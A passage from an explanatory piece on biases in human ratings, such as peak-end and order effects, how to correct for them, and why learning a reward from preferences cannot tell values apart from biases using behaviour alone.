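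In one experiment, participants saw the sum or the regret next to each clip but weren't told to use it. In another, they learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it. In the third, only the question changed. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the group steered towards the sum answered which path had "better immediate outcomes", and the group steered towards regret answered which path reflected "better decision-making".

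| Method | Target | People (method / control) | Choices closer to the target? | Learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Sum | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Sum | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
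| New question | Sum | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the number had a clear effect, but the researcher must already know the true rewards to do it. Training is more practical. However, people who learned to calculate regret in one game and then had to learn a second were less able to concentrate, and their choices did not move closer to regret. They may also have had little room to improve, because even untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted the sum.

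Training people to compare clips by their summed reward made their choices more predictable, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the reward being hard to identify from choices based on sums. If two clips are the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which clip has the higher sum, so even perfectly consistent choices don't reveal that constant.

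Changing the question is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes significantly shifted their choices towards regret instead.

None of these experiments tested whether training reduces the influence of peaks or endings. Instructions alone may not be enough. In Huber and colleagues' election game, people who learned late that they would judge the incumbent overweighted recent rounds, even though the researchers had told them to weight all rounds equally. Telling raters in advance what they will judge might therefore help more than reminding them afterwards to be fair.

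### Removing the influence of earlier items

When people rate several items in a row, each item and each answer can influence the next rating. If researchers know how strong these influences are, they can subtract them from the ratings.

Suppose a diner rates restaurants from 1 to 5, and 3 is her average. A good meal lowers her next rating by contrast, and a high rating pulls the next one up:

rating = impression − 0.3 × (previous impression − 3) + 0.1 × (previous rating − 3)

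Her first meal makes an impression of 5, and she rates it 5. She then rates the second meal 3. The first meal lowers this second rating by 0.6 and her first rating raises it by 0.2, so her impression of the second meal is 3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.4.

Researchers can't observe impressions, so they have to estimate the whole series of them from the ratings. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) developed statistical methods for this in *Decontaminating Human Judgments by Removing Sequential Dependencies*. They tested the methods on judgements of length, where they knew the right answers, and reduced people's errors by more than 20%.

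Ratings of restaurants or chatbots are harder to correct because there is no right answer to check them against. The two influences also vary in strength, so a correction estimated for one kind of rating could make another kind worse. Showing items in random order is safer because no item always follows a better or worse one. The influence of earlier items becomes noise, which averages out over many raters.

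Neither method removes the effect of order within a single experience. A researcher can shuffle the order of ten restaurants, but can't reorder the courses of a meal without changing the meal. If a diner gives extra weight to dessert, the rating will still reflect that extra weight.

### Why a better prediction can preserve the bias

A more accurate model of ratings reproduces whatever biases the ratings contain. If a system then maximises the predicted rating, it will favour strong peaks and good endings whenever they are an easy way to raise the rating.

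To see what difference this makes, suppose a travel company asks guests to rate each day of a holiday and then the holiday as a whole, with zero meaning neither good nor bad. It runs a regression and finds that this formula fits the overall ratings perfectly:

overall rating = 0.5 × mean + 0.2 × peak + 0.3 × end

The weights are invented. The company's planning program now has to choose between three holidays.

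| Daily ratings | Overall rating | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-6-6-6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 3-9-3-7 | 6.65 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 5-5-5-5-5-5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 30 |

The program will pick the second holiday if it maximises the overall rating, the first if it maximises the mean, and the third if it maximises the total. The regression is equally accurate whichever target the company picks, so the company can't use accuracy to choose between them.

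Overall ratings also reward the program for shifting its budget towards the last day. On a four-day holiday, improving an ordinary day by one point raises the mean by a quarter of a point, which adds 0.125 to the overall rating. The same improvement to the last day adds 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425, more than three times as much. On a fourteen-day holiday, an ordinary day adds only 0.036 and the last day 0.336, more than nine times as much. A program that maximises overall ratings may neglect most of the holiday, even if those ratings mostly follow the mean.

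The company can ignore the extra weights and use the mean or total of the daily ratings if it cares about guests' experience, or keep the whole formula if it wants guests to have good memories. It can't use a regression to choose between these targets, because the choice depends on whether feelings during an experience or memories of it matter more.

Most companies have only overall ratings, but they could collect daily ratings from a small group of guests and use them to estimate the weights. They could then use the weights to work out the value of each part of a holiday from everyone else's overall ratings. For example, if a researcher knew that the dental patient followed the peak-end rule, this method would give polishing its true value of −4 instead of +2.

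The weights would have to come from people answering the same question about the same kind of experience. Scharbert and colleagues found clear effects of the peak and end when people said how happy they were in general, but none when people estimated their average response. Weights based on answers to one of these questions would therefore be wrong for correcting answers to the other.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from biases

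*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that no learning algorithm, however powerful, can work out people's values and biases from behaviour alone.

One approach treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. A bias is a feature of the planner. An algorithm has only the choices from which to infer both parts, but many combinations of the two produce the same choices.

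Suppose the dental patient always chooses the visit with an added mild ending. There are several possible explanations:

- She dislikes every minute of discomfort, but she judges visits by their peak and end.
- She judges perfectly and values a mild ending for its own sake.
- She hates mild endings and always chooses the visit she likes least.
- She has no preference at all and chooses from habit.

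The third explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts her choices as well as the others do. Showing her more visits wouldn't show which explanation is right, because an algorithm can adjust each one to fit whatever she chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists often deal with this kind of problem, doesn't solve this one. Once an algorithm has a description of what the patient does, it needs very little extra information to say that her goal is to do exactly that and that she pursues it perfectly. This explanation is therefore never much more complicated than the true one, and it can be simpler, because the true one has to describe both her values and her biases. An algorithm that looks for the simplest explanation may conclude that she has no biases.

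Researchers can still learn what people value, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this requires assumptions about people's values or about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observing behaviour alone. Modest assumptions can rule out many explanations. For example, assuming that the patient doesn't systematically choose what she likes least rules out the third explanation.

Other kinds of data can also help if researchers make assumptions about what the data mean. Moment ratings show that the patient finds polishing unpleasant, which is evidence against a reward of +2 if the reward represents her feelings. If she gives up her preference when she sees both visits side by side, that suggests the preference was a mistake, provided her judgement in the comparison is the better guide to what she values.

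Researchers can also measure a bias in a task where they know the right answer and then correct for it elsewhere. Vestergaard and Schultz could measure one with streams of coins because they paid participants according to the total value. A researcher who used their result to correct ratings of dental visits would have to assume that people weight late moments the same way in both tasks, and that the total is the right target for a dental visit even though no payment rule makes it so.
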